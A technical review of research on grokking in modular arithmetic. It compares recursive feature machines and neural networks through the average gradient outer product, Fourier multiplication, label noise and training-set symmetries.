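Mallinar and colleagues also tested the connection by penalizing the trace of the AGOP while training a neural network. If $W^\top W$ follows a power of the AGOP, this penalty should act much like weight decay on the first layer, which penalizes the trace of $W^\top W$. The trace of the AGOP is the average squared size of the Jacobian, so the penalty discourages the network from responding strongly to small changes in its inputs.

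Networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and a squaring activation were trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 61, using plain SGD with a learning rate of 1 and batches of 128. Without any penalty, test accuracy did not reach 100%. The network grokked with weight decay of 0.00001, and also when weight decay was replaced by a penalty of 0.001 times the trace of the AGOP.

Penalizing the AGOP is not equivalent to penalizing the weight norm. In a network that squares its hidden values, multiplying the first-layer weights by 10 and dividing the second-layer weights by 100 leaves the output unchanged for every input. The AGOP also stays the same, but the weight norm changes. So the experiment shows that a network can grok without a penalty on the weight norm itself. The norm could still have fallen as a side effect, and recording it during the run would show whether it did.

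The failure without a penalty is less informative, because other networks have grokked without weight decay. The experiment supports the link between weight decay and the AGOP, but it does not support the claim that the optimizer is irrelevant, because all three versions used gradient descent.

Walker and colleagues find a related role for the Jacobian. They limit the combined size of the Jacobian and an offset term at each training input, a constraint they compare to weight decay. They prove that when the data is sparse enough for the loss on each example to change independently, the best classifier under this constraint responds to changes in a training input only along that input's direction. A regularizer that pushes networks towards this property sped up grokking.

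### What the theory of RFMs proves

The reading of an RFM as a penalized regression becomes exact when the predictor is linear. A linear RFM computes $f(x) = ABx$, where B is a matrix of features and A is an output layer. Each round fits A by ridge regression on the features Bx. It then uses the whole predictor, F = AB, to replace B with

$$B_{\text{new}} = (F^\top F + \epsilon I)^{1/4}.$$

The Jacobian of a linear predictor is F at every input, so its average gradient outer product (AGOP) is $F^\top F$. On modular arithmetic, an RFM effectively applies the fourth root of the AGOP to its inputs. The small constant ε keeps B invertible.

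Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, show that this loop is the same as an older method called iteratively reweighted least squares. That method repeats a penalized regression, and after each fit it lowers the penalty on directions that the fit used heavily. Earlier work had made the connection for data that the model can fit exactly, and they extend it to noisy data. With inputs X and labels Y as columns, the loop converges on any fixed dataset to the unique minimizer of

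$$\frac{1}{2n}\|FX-Y\|^2 + \lambda \operatorname{tr}\!\big((F^\top F+\epsilon I)^{1/2}\big).$$

When ε is tiny, the penalty is λ times the sum of the singular values of F, which favours low-rank predictors. By a standard identity, that sum is the minimum of $\frac12(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$ over all factorizations $F = AB$, so it is the penalty that weight decay applies to a two-layer linear network. This is consistent with the formulas for G and Q, where $k'_{ij}$ and $\tau_{ij}$ both equal 1 for a linear kernel, making the AGOP and FACT updates identical.

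Cheng and colleagues also work out the path to this solution when the inputs vary equally in all directions and data are unlimited. The first round finds the relevant directions exactly, and later rounds only change their weights. With λ = 0.3 and ε = 0.04, the values in one of their simulations, their formula gives a direction of true strength 1 a fitted strength of 0.769 in the first round, 0.726 in the second and 0.715 in the third, approaching 0.711. The gap to that limit shrinks almost fourfold each round, with no flat stretch and no jump.

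With n examples in d dimensions, the features differ from this path by at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ in every round, so the RFM doesn't amplify its sampling errors here even though it reuses the same data each time. None of this extends to modular arithmetic, because a linear function of one-hot inputs can only add a number for the row to a number for the column, and no such function can fill in a modular addition table.

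*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* covers nonlinear targets, but only for one update. The inputs are random vectors of d entries, each 1 or −1, and the target is a polynomial that depends on only a few directions in the input space. With about $d^{m+\delta}$ examples, where δ is between 0 and 1, kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target with degree m or less. If that part involves all the relevant directions, and no single input entry carries too much of them, the leading eigenvectors of the AGOP recover those directions, even when the prediction error is still large.

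One RFM update then stretches the inputs along the relevant directions. How much this improves the second fit is only a conjecture, but further rounds lowered the test error in simulations with d = 100. The result supports Mallinar and colleagues' account because it proves that features can become useful before predictions are accurate.

The theorem's conditions fail on modular arithmetic, even apart from the different encoding. If we know a but not b, every sum is equally likely, so the degree-1 part of the target contains no information about the sum. All the information is in products of an entry for a with an entry for b, which have degree 2. Under the theorem, learning these products would take more than d² examples. Since d = 2p, that is more than 4p², but the whole table has only p² cells. The theorem also assumes a small set of relevant directions, whereas the RFM's features for modular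 arithmetic have full rank.

The theorem doesn't cover the sparse parity result either. A parity of four entries has no informative part below degree 4, so the theorem would need more than 50⁴, or 6.25 million, examples. The FACT version made its sudden transition with only 25,000. On both tasks, the first AGOP probably contains only a weak trace of the right features, which later rounds have to amplify. That could explain the flat stretch, but it is a conjecture. Cheng and colleagues list as an open problem the full path of a nonlinear RFM that reuses its data. A proof for modular arithmetic would also have to explain why the amplified pattern is circulant.

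### What survives of "no gradient descent, no weight norm"

An RFM groks without gradient descent. Its only randomness is in the choice of training cells. It has no random initial weights, no learning rate, no noise from small batches and no gradual fall in training loss, so a theory that needs any of these cannot cover every case of grokking. But RFM learning is still related to network training, because the RFM update approximates one that seeks the same kind of stationary point as gradient descent with weight decay.

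In some theories of grokking, the weight norm starts too large, and the network generalizes once weight decay has shrunk it. This cannot happen in an RFM with the quadratic kernel. Multiplying M by a positive constant multiplies all the similarities by the same factor, which cancels in ridgeless regression, so the predictions and the next AGOP stay the same. The argument is weaker for the Gaussian kernel, where rescaling M acts like changing the bandwidth.

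In other theories, such as circuit efficiency, the norm matters because training favors solutions that need less weight. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also gives weight decay a selective role, pruning the Fourier frequencies that a two-layer network does not use as features. Mallinar and colleagues say the RFM rules out circuit efficiency as a general explanation. But it does not rule out the preference itself, since each exact solve selects the smallest-norm predictor and the update of M approximately penalizes tr(M). To test for the preference directly, an experimenter could run an RFM with the quadratic kernel and compute the penalized quantity in every round, after rescaling M to its best size. If the preference is at work, this quantity should fall during the flat stretch.

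### Whether ten exact solves are a delay

An RFM's accuracy stays near zero for eight to ten rounds, while a network can take many thousands of steps to generalize. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because each RFM round includes an exact solve that can replace thousands of gradient descent steps. In the first round at p = 61, with half the table for training, the eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel's similarity matrix run from 0.303 to about 390. Plain gradient descent must keep its step size small enough for the largest eigenvalue. With a step size of 1/390, it would remove less than 0.1% of the slowest-shrinking part of the error per step, and would need about 9,000 steps to reduce that part a thousandfold.

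The number of rounds also depends partly on the algorithm's design. Averaging each new M with the old one, as the FACT version does, can lengthen the run without changing its fixed points. In the network runs that Mallinar and colleagues compared with the RFM, the measures of features improved for 5 to 10 epochs before the test loss moved. At their batch size, that is roughly 300 to 600 optimizer steps, though it looks like the RFM's delay when epochs and rounds are plotted on the same axis.

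The order of events does not depend on these units. An RFM fits its training data long before it generalizes, and its test accuracy then rises quickly relative to the delay, whereas in the division example of Power and colleagues the rise took several times longer than the delay. The RFM therefore groks by the definition used here.

An RFM refits its predictor at every step, so its delay corresponds to only part of a network's, because a network's output layer can lag behind its features. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that this lag can account for the whole delay in some networks. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, specially constructed initial weights and a random training set, for large primes. With high probability, an output layer refitted to the training data is accurate from the first update, while the network itself becomes accurate only at the end of the period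 they analyse. A machine that refitted its predictor at every step would show no delay there. A fair comparison of the two systems would therefore measure the network's delay only up to the point where a refitted output layer generalizes.

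## Whether the kernel machine and the networks learn the same solution

Comparing the update rules of an RFM and a neural network does not show whether they learn the same solution. Test accuracy cannot distinguish their solutions either once both models fill in the whole table correctly. They can still differ in their features, how they calculate answers from those features, their outputs for inputs that are not valid pairs of numbers, and how well they perform with worse training data.

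### The features of trained networks

Mallinar and colleagues trained a separate network on each of the four operations modulo 61. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and each unit squared the weighted sum of its inputs:

$$f(x) = W_2\,(W_1x)^2 .$$

They trained on half the table for 50 epochs, about 2,900 optimizer steps, using AdamW and squared loss. These networks grokked too.

The neural feature matrix $W_1^\top W_1$ had the same kind of stripes as an RFM's feature matrix. For multiplication and division, the stripes again appeared only after reordering by the discrete logarithm. The square root of the network's AGOP looked much the same, and its correlation with the neural feature matrix was 0.955 for addition, 0.942 for subtraction, 0.924 for multiplication and 0.929 for division.

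Each of these correlations compares two matrices from the same network, so they support the neural feature ansatz but do not measure how similar a network is to an RFM. The evidence for that similarity is that both have block-circulant features. Correlating the two systems' matrices directly would add little, since many different circulant blocks work equally well. Correlating only the off-diagonal blocks within a network would test the ansatz better, because a correlation over all entries can be high merely because both of the network's matrices have a strong diagonal.

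Networks, like kernel machines, benefit from ready-made features. Mallinar and colleagues transformed the one-hot inputs with a random block-circulant matrix, which supplies the circular order of the numbers to either kind of model. Networks trained on 17.5% of the table, about 650 cells, reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay. On plain one-hot inputs, the networks had not reached 100% after 3,000 epochs.

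The transformation in both experiments is the fourth root of the hand-built matrix, which has negative eigenvalues. For example, the vector with 1 throughout its first half and −1 throughout its second is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is minus the sum of a column of C, about −30 at p = 61. The fourth root is therefore not a real matrix unless the experimenter removes or changes the directions with negative eigenvalues, so anyone repeating either experiment has to decide how to handle them.

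Some of the resemblance between the two systems comes from the choice of models. If $D_c$ is the diagonal matrix of output weights for answer c, the network's score for that answer is

$$f_c(x) = x^\top B_c\,x, \qquad B_c = W_1^\top D_c W_1 .$$

An RFM with the quadratic kernel also scores each answer by $x^\top B_c x$, but with a different formula for $B_c$. Both models therefore learn functions from the same family, and both are trained to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest.

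### Addition by Fourier transform

Mallinar and colleagues also propose that the kernel machine and the networks both use the Fourier multiplication algorithm. The input consists of u, the one-hot vector of a, followed by v, the one-hot vector of b, and F is the Fourier transform matrix. The algorithm for addition has three steps.

1. Transform both halves, giving Fu and Fv.
2. Multiply the two results entry by entry.
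3. For each possible answer c, multiply each entry of that product by the complex conjugate of the matching entry of $Fe_c$, where $e_c$ is the one-hot vector of c. Add up the results and multiply the total by $\sqrt p$. This is the score for c.

Take 1 + 2 modulo 3, where $\omega = e^{-2\pi i/3}$ and $\omega^3 = 1$. The first step gives

$$Fe_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(1,\ \omega,\ \omega^2), \qquad Fe_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}(1,\ \omega^2,\ \omega^4).$$

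Multiplying entry by entry adds the exponents:

$$\tfrac13(1,\ \omega^3,\ \omega^6) = \tfrac13(1,\ 1,\ 1).$$

This product is $Fe_0$ divided by $\sqrt3$, so it already encodes the answer 0. The third step gives answer c the score $\frac13(1+\omega^{-c}+\omega^{-2c})$. For c = 0 the score is 1. For c = 1 and c = 2 it is 0, because the three cube roots of 1 sum to zero.

The algorithm works for every pair of numbers and needs no training. It also gives an output when the halves are not one-hot, since the three steps together amount to

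$$\text{score}_c = \sum_{i+j=c} u_i v_j ,$$

with i + j taken modulo p. Mathematicians call this the circular convolution of u and v.

### Whether trained networks use it

Nanda, Chan and colleagues identified this algorithm in 2023 by analyzing one-layer transformers that had learned modular addition. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), the transformers' weights contained waves of three to eight frequencies. For each frequency, the network placed the numbers on a circle and appeared to add their angles, which is the same as multiplying complex numbers. Researchers later called this the "clock". Also in 2023, Zhong and co-authors reported that other transformers learned a "pizza" algorithm instead, which averages the two points on the circle rather than multiplying them.

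Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They re-examined the published clock and pizza networks, which had learned addition modulo 59. They grouped the first-layer neurons after attention by frequency and analysed each group as a whole. In both kinds of network, two directions explained more than 99% of a group's variation, and the group's activations along those directions formed the disc that results from adding two points on a circle.

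By contrast, in a network that receives the two numbers side by side, the variation within neuron groups was split among four directions, with about a quarter in each, so the first layer kept the two circles separate. The networks that Mallinar and colleagues trained also receive their inputs side by side. In such networks, the multiplication has to come from the nonlinearity.

A short calculation shows how squaring can do this. Suppose a hidden unit responds to a with the wave $\cos(\theta a+\varphi)$ and to b with $\cos(\theta b+\psi)$, where θ = 2πk/p for some frequency k. Squaring their sum produces the term

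$$2\cos(\theta a+\varphi)\cos(\theta b+\psi) = \cos(\theta(a+b)+\varphi+\psi)+\cos(\theta(a-b)+\varphi-\psi).$$

Suppose the unit's output weight for answer c is $\cos(\theta c+\varphi+\psi)$. Across many units whose phases φ and ψ are independent and evenly spread, every term averages to zero except $\frac12\cos(\theta(a+b-c))$. For p = 61, summing $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ over all frequencies k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 gives 30 for the correct answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. Apart from scale and a constant, this is the output of the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

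The separate weights for a and b matter because a network that uses the same weights for both produces different scores from the algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyses such networks. Sharing the weights forces φ = ψ, so the squares of the individual waves no longer average out and produce false peaks at the answers 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one. The network still answers correctly because the true peak is the highest.

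That work also shows that the network needs the squaring, or something close to it. The experimenters trained a network with the ReLU activation on addition modulo 23, then replaced the activation without retraining. With the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, accuracy was still 100%. With the cube or no nonlinearity, it fell to about 4%, roughly the rate of random guessing.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) checked the phases in ReLU networks with separate weights for the two inputs. The networks had 256 hidden units and learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the table. In every unit with a clear frequency, that frequency was the same for a, b and the output. The output phase was almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, with a circular correlation of 0.9986. But the input weights were close to square waves, which switch between a high and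 a low value, rather than the smooth waves of the textbook algorithm.

The frequencies and the phase relation are well established for shallow networks with one-hot inputs, and they are enough to produce the algorithm's output. For transformers, researchers agree about the circles but not about how the network combines them.

The number of frequencies a network learns also depends on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues find that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number learned to a handful. An RFM's circulant block generally contains all frequencies, with unequal weights, so it resembles the shallow one-hot networks that Mallinar and colleagues compared it with. A network that used only five frequencies would respond to at most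 20 of the 122 input directions at p = 61. The case for a shared solution is therefore weaker for the transformers in which grokking first appeared.

### What the theorem about kernel machines proves

The theoretical evidence that kernel machines use the algorithm is Theorem 5.1 of Mallinar and colleagues. It concerns subtraction and trains a separate quadratic-kernel machine for each answer c, with the feature matrix

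$$M_c = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & C^c\\ (C^c)^\top & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

C is the circulant matrix with a single 1 in each row, one place to the right of the diagonal, so its power $C^c$ shifts a vector by c places. By the theorem, ridgeless regression on the whole table then yields the Fourier multiplication algorithm for subtraction.

The theorem's setup differs from an RFM's because it uses the full table, which leaves nothing to generalize to, and a separate matrix for each answer, whereas an RFM has a single matrix for all answers. Each $M_c$ also squares to the identity and has a zero diagonal, so half of its eigenvalues are −1. An RFM could never learn such a matrix, because the square root of an AGOP has no negative eigenvalues. The theorem also uses circulant blocks for subtraction and Hankel blocks for addition, the reverse of the pairing that makes cells with the same answer similar.

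The theorem's conclusion needs a small correction too. The following calculation is not in the paper. For a training cell (a, b), the quantity inside the quadratic kernel is $x^\top M_c z = u_{b-c}+v_{a+c}$. Renumber the training cells with i = b − c and j = a + c, and write $\beta_{ij}$ for their coefficients. Expanding the square gives

$$f_c(u,v) = \sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}\,(u_i+v_j)^2 = \sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}\,\big(u_i^2+v_j^2+2u_iv_j\big).$$

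To fit the labels, $\beta_{ij}$ must equal a constant λ, plus one half where i − j = c. Requiring a score of 0 for wrong answers gives λ = −1/(2p + 2). The printed proof has −2/(2p + 2), although the equation just before it gives the smaller value. Each row and each column of β then sums to 1/(2p + 2), so

$$f_c(u,v) = \sum_{i-j=c}u_iv_j \;+\; \frac{\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2}{2p+2} \;-\; \frac{\big(\sum_i u_i\big)\big(\sum_j v_j\big)}{p+1}.$$

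The first term is the algorithm's output for subtraction. For one-hot inputs the other two terms cancel, so the match is exact on the table. For other inputs it is approximate. If the second half of the input is blank, for example, the algorithm gives every answer a score of 0, while the kernel machine at p = 61 gives every answer 1/124, or about 0.008. The extra terms do not depend on c, so the highest-scoring answer is the same.

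The circulant matrix is also unnecessary. Multiplying the encoding of cell (a, b) by $M_c$ gives the encoding of another cell, (b − c, a + c), so the matrix only shuffles the cells, which makes no difference when the training set contains every cell. Setting M to the identity, as an RFM does in its first round, gives the same predictor. Yet in that first round an RFM does worse than guessing on cells outside its training set. The theorem therefore cannot explain why circulant features help a machine trained on only part of the table. The evidence that they do help comes from the experiments with random circulant features.

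Later work often credits the theorem with more than it proves. Swaroop cites the paper for the claim that the algorithm arises in non-neural models, and Pasternak writes that RFMs use their block-circulant features to implement the algorithm.

A version of the conclusion does hold for both systems, for a simpler reason. Any predictor of the form $x^\top B_cx$ that gives exact labels on the whole addition table must satisfy

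$$2Q_{ab} = Y_{ab} - P_{aa} - R_{bb}.$$

Here P and R are the two diagonal blocks of $B_c$, Q is the off-diagonal block, and $Y_{ab}$ is 1 if a + b = c and 0 otherwise. This fixes how the predictor multiplies entries of u with entries of v, giving the circular convolution plus terms that depend on only one of the two numbers. An RFM with the quadratic kernel and a squaring network must therefore both come close to the algorithm when their test loss is close to zero, whatever features they use.

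The table does not constrain the off-diagonal entries of P and R, because a one-hot half never has two ones. Mallinar and colleagues argue that the two systems generalize the same way to inputs with other real values, but these entries could differ between the systems. Running trained models on inputs with two ones in the same half would test the claim directly.

### Why neither model finds the four-dimensional solution

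The rank-4 solution that Mallinar and colleagues describe places the numbers on a single circle, so it uses only one frequency and four coordinates. Its score for answer c is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The last step keeps the highest score and sets the others to zero. For multiplication, the same construction works on discrete logarithms, with p − 1 as the modulus inside the cosine and a separate rule for zero.

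Both systems learned full-rank features instead, but for the quadratic models this follows mostly from the set-up rather than from a shared tendency. With a feature matrix of rank 4, the quadratic kernel can combine only 10 independent functions of the input. The similarity matrix of the 1,860 training cells then has no inverse, so ridgeless regression cannot fit arbitrary labels. For an RFM with this kernel, the similarity matrix is invertible only if the feature matrix has rank at least 61.

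A squaring network has a similar limit. It could answer every cell correctly using only the four coordinates above, since the cosine is highest for the right answer. But the targets of 1 and 0 contain all 61 frequency components in equal amounts, and the four coordinates provide only three, so such a network could remove at most 3/61, or about 5%, of the squared error over the whole table. Squared loss therefore favors learning the other frequencies. The Gaussian kernel has no such limit, so full-rank features in a Gaussian RFM are stronger evidence of a preference.

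Networks trained for classification do not have to match these targets, but a single frequency still gives the correct answer only a small lead over wrong ones. At p = 61, the cosine is 1 for the correct answer and 0.995 for the two nearest wrong answers. McCracken and colleagues prove that this lead grows quickly as a network adds frequencies. By their formula, five random frequencies at this modulus have at least a 90% chance of giving the correct answer a lead of more than a tenth of its own score. Single-frequency solutions were rare in their experiments and occurred only at the edge of the range of training settings that worked.

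### Where the kernel machine falls behind

An RFM is worse than a neural network at finding features when the labels are noisy, whatever the two have in common on clean data. Pasternak found a 68-point gap in test accuracy at 32% label noise. The gap came mainly from the features, since a kernel machine performed far better under the noise when it was given the network's features.

Noise also damages the network's features, which were worse at 32% noise than at 16%, though still far better than the RFM's. During long training at 32% noise, the network's test accuracy peaked and then fell, while a kernel machine using the network's first-layer features from the same point in training kept improving. With a ReLU activation, the gap in accuracy reached 30 points. Noise therefore seems to damage the network's predictions mostly through its later layers.

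However, networks are not always this robust. Swaroop found that test accuracy fell from above 99.9% without noise to 92.7% with 5% wrong labels, 55% with 10% and 0.4% with 30%. These networks used a larger modulus and were trained on a smaller share of the table. Swaroop also measured accuracy at the end of training, while Pasternak recorded the best test accuracy during training. The 68-point gap therefore applies only to particular networks at their peak accuracy, and a network trained for longer on less data might not have been ahead at all.

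Even the networks that failed had learned something about addition. Swaroop measured the main frequency and phases of each hidden unit, then replaced all the weights with ideal waves with those values. At 30% noise, this raised accuracy from 0.4% to 95.8%. In both sets of experiments, the network's weights contained more usable structure than you would expect from its accuracy.

Pasternak also drew the training set with replacement, giving extra weight to pairs in which both numbers were divisible by 3. The RFM's accuracy fell as the weight increased, while the network's hardly changed. But the RFM did badly even with equal weights, and removing the repeated examples made almost no difference. Its accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of distinct pairs in the training set, so most of the gap between the RFM and the network reflects missing pairs rather than the imbalance itself. It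 makes sense that repeated examples don't help an exact fit, because once the machine reproduces a label, a second copy adds no constraint.

Leaving out whole categories of cells produced a similar gap. Pasternak tried seven exclusions on multiplication, such as all odd numbers or all pairs whose second number was larger than the first. The network did better in six. It did poorly only when the training data contained just the squares, where both numbers are the same.

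The compact encoding by remainders cuts an input from 122 entries to 42 for the smallest divisors. With this encoding, both models reached their best accuracy within the first two rounds or epochs. The network's advantage was clearest on addition and subtraction with larger divisors.

### Changing the training labels

Pasternak then modified the RFM to close these gaps, building on an unpublished method by Mallinar and Belkin. The result, the K-Inverse-RFM, transforms the training labels before each fit. In its basic form the coefficients are

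$$\alpha = (K+\lambda I)^{-1}K^{-1}Y ,$$

where an ordinary RFM would use $K^{-1}Y$. The machine thus learns to output the coefficients of the ordinary fit instead of the labels themselves. It also uses a weighted average of recent AGOPs, in which rounds with a lower training loss count for more, and a ridge λ of 0.01 instead of 0.00001.

Pasternak attributes the benefit to answers sharing features. The eigenvalues of K may be a second reason. With the quadratic kernel and the whole table, the first-round eigenvalues at p = 61 are 124 for the overall average, 63 for patterns that depend only on the row or only on the column, and 2 for everything else. Multiplying the labels by $K^{-1}$ divides each pattern by its eigenvalue, so compared with the patterns of eigenvalue 2, the row and column patterns shrink about 30 times more. They contain no information about modular addition, but they vary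 by chance in a random half of the table with some wrong labels. Shrinking them might keep that variation out of the AGOP.

With noisy labels, the modified machine closed an average of 64% of the gap between the RFM and the network. It was up to 39.3 points more accurate than the RFM, and it was comparable to the network until about 14% of the labels were wrong. It also beat the RFM by 53 points on training sets drawn with replacement at equal weights, and did better than the RFM on every exclusion.

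On the encodings by remainders, it beat both the RFM and the network in five of six comparisons. For these encodings, the labels were multiplied by K raised to a positive exponent, which the thesis gives as 0.4 in one place and 0.6 in another. This emphasizes the directions with large eigenvalues, while the basic form does the opposite, so the explanation based on row and column patterns cannot apply to these cases.

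The AGOP is still the only source of features in the modified machine, so a large part of the original shortfall comes from the predictor whose AGOP is computed, rather than from a limit on the features an AGOP can provide. It is less clear which of the changes caused the improvement. A thousandfold larger ridge stops a kernel machine from fitting wrong labels exactly, and could reduce the damage from noise by itself. Running an ordinary RFM with the same ridge and averaging, but with untransformed labels, would separate their effect from that of transforming the labels.

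## How the choice of training examples decides whether the jump happens

Noisy labels make an RFM less accurate, but it can also fail when trained on correct labels for almost the whole table. Tomàs and colleagues trained RFMs on every cell except one. At p = 61, an RFM can learn the entire table from a random half of the cells, but when trained on 3,720 cells, twice as many, it still got the remaining cell wrong. When they held out two cells, the RFM could get both right, depending on which two. They attribute this to symmetry. If the training set shares a certain symmetry with the task, the RFM learns only that symmetry.

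### The symmetries of an addition table

A rearrangement of the table is a symmetry of the task if it never changes an answer. Adding k to a and subtracting k from b is one example, and swapping the two numbers is another. Combining them gives two families of maps, with all numbers taken modulo p:

$$\text{rotation: } (a,b)\to(a+k,\;b-k), \qquad \text{reflection: } (a,b)\to(b-k,\;a+k).$$

The p rotations and p reflections make 2p maps in all, and they combine in the same way as the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with p corners.

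Applying a reflection twice brings every cell back to where it started. A reflection leaves a cell in place when b − k = a, so for each cell there is exactly one such reflection, the one with k = b − a. Every other reflection exchanges the cell with a different one that has the same sum, its mirror image under that reflection. Modulo 5, for example, five cells have the sum 0, and the reflections act on them as follows:

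| k | Cell left in place | Cells exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | (1,4) with (4,1), (2,3) with (3,2) |
| 1 | (2,3) | (0,0) with (4,1), (1,4) with (3,2) |
| 2 | (4,1) | (0,0) with (3,2), (1,4) with (2,3) |
| 3 | (1,4) | (0,0) with (2,3), (3,2) with (4,1) |
| 4 | (3,2) | (0,0) with (1,4), (2,3) with (4,1) |

In the whole table, the reflection with a given k leaves the p cells (a, a + k) in place. These cells form a wrapped diagonal, which is the main diagonal when k = 0.

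Tomàs and colleagues present the 2p maps as the full symmetry group of modular addition, which is correct for maps that rename a and b separately, with or without swapping them. Modulo 5, there are 10 such maps. If a map could send each cell of the addition table to any other cell with the same sum, there would be 120⁵, or about 25 billion. Only the 10 matter for an RFM, because they are the only ones that simply reorder the entries of the one-hot input.

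### Training sets that block the jump

In their main experiment, Tomàs and colleagues held out the 61 cells (a, a) and trained on the other 3,660. This training set is symmetric under the swap, since it contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b). Test accuracy was 0%. They then moved randomly chosen cells from the training set to the test set, leaving their mirror images unpaired. They did the same for multiplication, holding out the 60 cells (a, 35a).

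| Task and kernel | Cells moved | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, Gaussian | 0 | 0% |
| | 1 | 98% |
| Addition, quadratic | 0 | 0% |
| | 100 | 62% |
| | 200 | 91% |
| Multiplication, Gaussian | 0 | 0% |
| | 10 | 13% |
| | 20 | 98% |
| Multiplication, quadratic | 0 | 0% |
| | 100 | 65% |
| | 200 | 97% |

For addition with the Gaussian kernel, removing a single training cell was enough to get about 61 of the 62 test cells right.

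The result depended on which cells they removed from the training set. At p = 53, they moved cells to the test set together with their mirror images, so that the training set stayed symmetric. Test accuracy, averaged over five runs of 60 rounds, remained near zero with either kernel, however many cells they moved. Returning some of the diagonal cells (a, a) to the training set didn't help either. Each diagonal cell is its own mirror image, so adding it keeps the training set symmetric.

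The failure with one held-out cell follows the same rule. For every cell, one reflection leaves that cell in place, and the rest of the table is symmetric under that reflection. With two held-out cells, the machine failed when both lay on the same wrapped diagonal and succeeded otherwise. The rule also predicts failure when the two held-out cells have the same sum, because some reflection swaps them.

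Composite moduli have larger families of symmetries. For modulus 32, Tomàs and colleagues held out the cells that stay in place under any of two, four or eight evenly spaced reflections. With eight reflections, they held out 256 of the 1,024 cells. The RFM failed on the held-out cells every time. A random half of a table almost never has any of these symmetries, so the original grokking experiments could not have revealed the problem.

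However, exact symmetry can't be the whole criterion. Moving one cell destroys it, yet multiplication with the Gaussian kernel was only at 13% after ten moves, and the quadratic kernel needed hundreds. In these cases, a nearly symmetric training set seems almost as bad as an exactly symmetric one. Tomàs and colleagues leave the difference between the kernels to future work. Part of the difference between the tasks may come from the modulus, since multiplication modulo 61 amounts to addition modulo 60. With an even modulus, a wrapped diagonal contains only half the possible answers, each twice.

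### Learning one reflection

After training on a random half of the table, an RFM has many stripes of different values in its off-diagonal blocks. After training on everything except the cells (a, a + k) for a fixed k, it has one prominent stripe in each of those blocks, in the same position as in the permutation matrix that performs the reflection for that k.

The earlier formula for the similarity of two cells shows what a single stripe does. For cells (a, b) and (a′, b′) that share no digit, the feature matrix contributes $\gamma_{a-b'}+\gamma_{a'-b}$, where $\gamma_d$ is the value on the wrapped diagonal numbered d. If only $\gamma_{-k}$ stands out, both terms are large exactly when

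$$(a',b') = (b-k,\;a+k).$$

A positive stripe therefore makes a cell especially similar to its mirror image, which has the same answer. If the mirror image is in the training set, the machine can copy its label, but this doesn't work for a cell that is its own mirror image. The single-stripe block is also perfectly circulant, which is a problem for any measure that checks only for circulant structure.

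Tomàs and colleagues tested this account by predicting which individual cells an RFM would get right. They took the feature matrix that an RFM had learned from a symmetric training set modulo 29, used it instead of the identity to initialize a new Gaussian RFM, and trained the new machine on a random half of the table. If the new machine can use only the one reflection, it should be right on exactly those test cells whose mirror images are in the training set. The results matched this prediction exactly for all 29 reflections, in both addition and subtraction.

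This is a much stricter test than comparing average accuracies, because it specifies the outcome for each of about 420 test cells. It also shows that an asymmetric training set is not always enough, because the new machine had one and, by the same rule, should still be right on only about half its test cells.

An asymmetric training set isn't always necessary either. In another run modulo 29, they held out the cells (a, a + 10) for testing, which normally leads to failure, but started from features that encode the swap of a and b. The swap maps each test cell to its mirror image on another diagonal, which was in the training set, and the machine got every test cell right. When they removed some of the mirror images from the training set, the machine got the corresponding test cells wrong, and when they removed all of them, it got every test cell wrong.

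### What a complete table would teach

Tomàs and colleagues do not prove that symmetric training sets lead to failure. The arguments in this part are not theirs and apply to an RFM that starts from the identity matrix.

Such a machine is permutation equivariant in the sense of Mohamadi and colleagues, so renaming the values of a, the values of b and the answers only renames the rows and columns of its feature matrix. Suppose the training set is the complete table. Rename a as a + k, b as b + l and each answer c as c + k + l. The result is the same table, so the RFM must learn the same matrix from it. But the renaming has moved the entries of the off-diagonal block C, so those entries must satisfy

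$$C_{i+l,\;j+k} = C_{ij}\quad\text{for every } k \text{ and } l .$$

Any position in the block can be reached from any other in this way, so all its entries are equal. This holds in every round, because each round starts from a matrix with the same property and applies the same steps. A constant block doesn't make cells with the same answer more similar to each other than to other cells. So an RFM trained on the complete table never learns anything useful about addition, however long it runs. The theorem of Mallinar and colleagues that assumes the full table avoids this problem only because it takes the circulant matrices as given.

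Informative stripes can therefore come only from gaps in the table, and the gaps must be irregular enough to break the symmetry. The values on the stripes depend on which cells are missing, so they differ from one random training set to the next. This is consistent with the success of random circulant features. Shifting a random training set gives another that is equally likely, so the off-diagonal block averaged over all training sets of a given size must again be constant. Averaging the learned matrices over many random training sets should therefore make the stripes fade, which would be easy to check.

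A similar argument proves the failure for addition modulo a prime p of at least 5 when the held-out cells are the main diagonal, meaning all the cells (a, a). Renaming both a and b by the rule x → ux + t, with u not zero, and each answer c as uc + 2t only rearranges the held-out cells, so the training set stays the same. With a suitable u and t, the rule can turn any pair of different numbers into any other such pair. Each block of the feature matrix can therefore contain only two values, one along its main diagonal and one everywhere else, which is the single-stripe pattern in the experiments.

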